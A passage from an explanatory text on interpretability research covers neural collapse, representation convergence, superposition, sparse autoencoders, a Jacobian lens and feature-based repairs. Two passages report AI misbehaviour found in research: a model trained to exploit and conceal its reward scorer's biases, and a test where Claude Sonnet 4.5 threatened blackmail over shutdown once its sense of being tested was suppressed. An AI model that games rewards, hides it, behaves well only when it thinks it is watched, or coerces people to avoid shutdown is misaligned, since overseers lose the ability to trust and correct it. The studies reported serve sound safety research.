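- These points spread out evenly around their common centre. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
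- The output weights for each class lined up with its point, so the network in effect chose the class whose point was nearest.

The researchers called this neural collapse and found it in three network designs on seven image datasets. The arrangement separates the classes as widely as possible, but it is poor evidence of good features. Zhihui Zhu and colleagues showed in 2021 that a large enough network also collapses when its labels are random. Collapse also removes differences within a class, so a last layer that represents all dogs the same way is of little use for telling breeds apart. This fits the earlier finding that late layers transfer worst.

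### Do networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that pictures and text record the same world, and that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. The paper proves a version of this for an idealised world in which every kind of observation preserves all the information, whereas real captions leave a lot out.

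Two networks have different units, so researchers cannot compare their activations number by number. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. For each picture, find the ten others with the most similar activations in a vision network.
3. For its caption, find the ten others with the most similar activations in a language model.
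4. Count the items that appear on both lists and divide by ten.

Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 on average. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means that fewer than two neighbours out of ten were shared. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was a strong match with some noise or a poor match.

Other measures compare all the similarities or distances in a collection at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on these measures for reasons unrelated to convergence. The similarity expected by chance rises with the number of activations per item. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score high.

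To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles they set a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

(observed − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if this is negative. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 becomes about 0.08. The table shows how closely similarity to vision networks tracked the ability of the language models, as a correlation.

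| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (all similarities at once) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (mismatch after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that this comparison mixed two differences, because the neighbour measure is local and also ignores exact distances. They connected all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two networks shared. This measure covers the whole collection but ignores the links' lengths, and it also generally rose with model size. The trend flattened when the shared links had to have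 similar lengths.

A more serious objection is that the score depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other vehicle, so both networks pick it. Among millions, a vision network may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement within pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models held up under the same kind of enlargement, so the measure alone does not explain the fall. Agreement between vision and language networks on the nearest 1% of items remained stable, so the two kinds of network seem to share broad categories but not fine detail.

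Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend levelled off for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced this partly to the captions. Across 21 language models, a model's general knowledge correlated with its similarity to a vision network at 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and at 0.66 with detailed captions written for the purpose. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with similarity. But each test used 1,024 image-caption pairs, so the results did not answer the objection about fine detail.

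Even a close match would be weak evidence of reliability, because networks trained on similar data can share the same shortcuts.

### Several features in one neuron

To find the cause of an error, an engineer needs to know what individual features mean. Single neurons are often a poor guide, because one neuron in a language model may respond to several unrelated things. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied an explanation called superposition. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons.

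Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds up the results. If only A is present, the total is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and the function max(0, x) turns the negative totals into zero. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the totals for A and B are only 0.5 each. Sharing neurons therefore does harm only when features occur together, which is uncommon because most features of text are rare. Sharing also means that the second neuron responds to both B and C, so nobody can give it a single label. A network with thousands of neurons can fit far more directions that hardly interfere.

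A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small network that converts a layer's activations x into a much longer list f, keeps only the k largest entries, and rebuilds the activations from them:

f = TopK(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Each column of W₂ is a candidate feature, which researchers label by reading the passages that activate it. In 2024 Anthropic built such a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers raised its activation artificially, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature affected the output.

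These dictionaries are incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary's features in 2024, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The features found also depend partly on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries on the same activations but with different random starting weights, and only about 30% of the features matched.

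Testing features one at a time can also miss their combined effect. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) identified 51 features that formed early in the training of a small language model and persisted. When tested individually, these features appeared no more important than others. Removing all 51 together raised the loss by 0.90, which cuts the typical probability of the right token to about 41% of its former value. Removing 52 narrower features had almost no effect. The contrast was weaker in a somewhat larger model, where removing the corresponding groups raised the loss by 0.52 and 0.24. In the smaller model, most of the effect came from features that handle the boundaries between bytes of text, not from features whose meanings people can easily read.

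### Words a model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues described a way to list concepts that a model might put into words in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a layer's activations, h, would change the final layer's activations at the same and later positions in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a table, J, for each layer. Rescaling Jh and multiplying it by the model's output weights gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activations tend to make the model produce, now or later.

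In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Swapping the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so all four depended on one shared representation.

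The researchers compare this part of the network to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain is a small shared channel that passes information to many separate systems. This part of the network accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. To test its importance, they split the representation of each concept into the part that the lens can describe and the rest. Replacing the first part, about 6–7% of the variation, with that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

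The model does most of its work without these representations. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage, but its multi-step reasoning nearly disappeared. In another test, they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in normal Spanish when asked to.

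Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on models with planted faults. One had learned to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on ordinary requests, such as an arithmetic question, but never for a similar model without the fault. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which words to look for.

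The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic was studying its own models, but it published its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report also changed partly in response to outside questions.

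### The same picture from different networks

In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that produce the same output but arose in different ways. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites among random variations. A small network produced each picture by turning the coordinates of each point into a colour. For pictures including a skull, a butterfly and an apple, they used gradient descent to train a second network of the same design to reproduce the image.

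The two networks produced nearly identical outputs from different internal representations. Changing a single weight in the bred skull network could open the mouth or close an eye, while changing one in the trained network usually distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues called the trained network's representation fractured, because it computed one idea in separate pieces, and entangled, because it mixed ideas that should be independent.

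Two networks that produce the same output can differ in how easy they are to repair. In an invented example, two networks draw identical pictures of a face, where x is the horizontal position and 0 is the middle. The first computes the distance from the middle, |x|, and draws an eye wherever it equals 0.4. The second has one part that draws an eye at −0.4 and another that draws one at 0.4. Because the pictures are identical, both networks have the same loss. But to move the eyes apart evenly, an engineer has to change only one number in the first network, while in the second they have to change two and know that the two must change together.

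The experiment has limits. Each trained network learned only one picture, so training did not reward it for finding structure that would apply to other faces. Many human choices shaped the bred networks, and the researchers selected striking examples. They also cited failures of large models as suggestive evidence, but offered no comparable measurements of those models' internal representations.

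### Taxi routes and orbits

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested networks on tasks with a known underlying structure. In 2024 they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models proposed a legal next turn almost every time, and a simple classifier could usually identify the taxi's current junction from the activations, so by the usual standards the models had learned the map.

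The researchers then applied a stricter test, based on the fact that two routes to the same junction, with the same destination, should allow exactly the same continuations, while routes to different junctions should differ in at least some. The models often failed. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a model's routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which passed over others at impossible angles. These errors affected performance once the task changed. Forcing detours at only 1% of turns cut the share of valid journeys from nearly 100% to about two-thirds for a model trained on the shortest routes. A model trained on random walks did much better, probably because its training data included more of the unusual turns.

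A second study, in 2025, used simulated planets. A transformer trained on millions of orbits predicted later positions very accurately. Newton explained such orbits by a force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues took a model that predicted orbits and trained it further on a small number of force values to test whether it would predict other forces by Newton's law of gravitation. The formula that best fitted its predictions was not Newton's, and it differed between samples of solar systems. The model could apparently continue an orbit from its shape without representing the masses and distances that produce it.

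It is fair to reply that the program was meant to predict positions and its training never required forces, but this does not help someone who wants to reuse the model for a new task. Another reply is that the result depends on the training set-up. In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that a transformer formed a representation of Newton's forces after several changes, including limiting it to the most recent positions. With a longer history it fitted ellipses. Other networks have learned a usable structure without such help. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one on legal moves in the board game Othello, read the state of the board from its activations, and changed its next moves by editing those activations.

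Greater size alone does not solve this problem. Vafa and colleagues gave large language models of 2025 a similar force problem in the prompt, and the formulas fitted to their predictions were again wrong, although Newton's law was surely in the training text. Newer models may do better. The results from Claude are mixed. It used one representation of France to answer four different questions, but when researchers changed which language it named for a Spanish passage, it still continued the passage in Spanish.

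### From reading a feature to repairing a fault

The best examples of repairing a network by inspecting it resemble the correction of the asthma rule. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier, built on a language model, to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers listed the features behind its decisions, examined what each responded to, and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the task. On biographies balanced by gender, its accuracy rose from about 62% to 88% without retraining. However, the researchers had planted the fault themselves, and the model had only 70 million weights.

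Inspecting the inside of a large model has also explained some of its errors. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that normally lead it to decline a question, and others that suppress those features when a name is familiar. If the name is familiar but the model has stored little about the person, it may invent an answer. Switching the features on or off changed what the model did, which showed that they were a cause of its behavior. But the method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even a short prompt took hours of work, whereas MYCIN could immediately print the rules behind any of its conclusions.

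Removing a feature can also do harm. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, though it had the chance. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these and related representations, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour had depended partly on signs that the situation was a test. The experiment revealed this dependence, which ordinary testing could not have done, but it did not give the model a better reason to behave well.

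The researchers trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in tasks that nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Suppressing the new representations undid most of the improvement. In this case the researchers repaired the model by retraining it and used inspection to find out why that worked.
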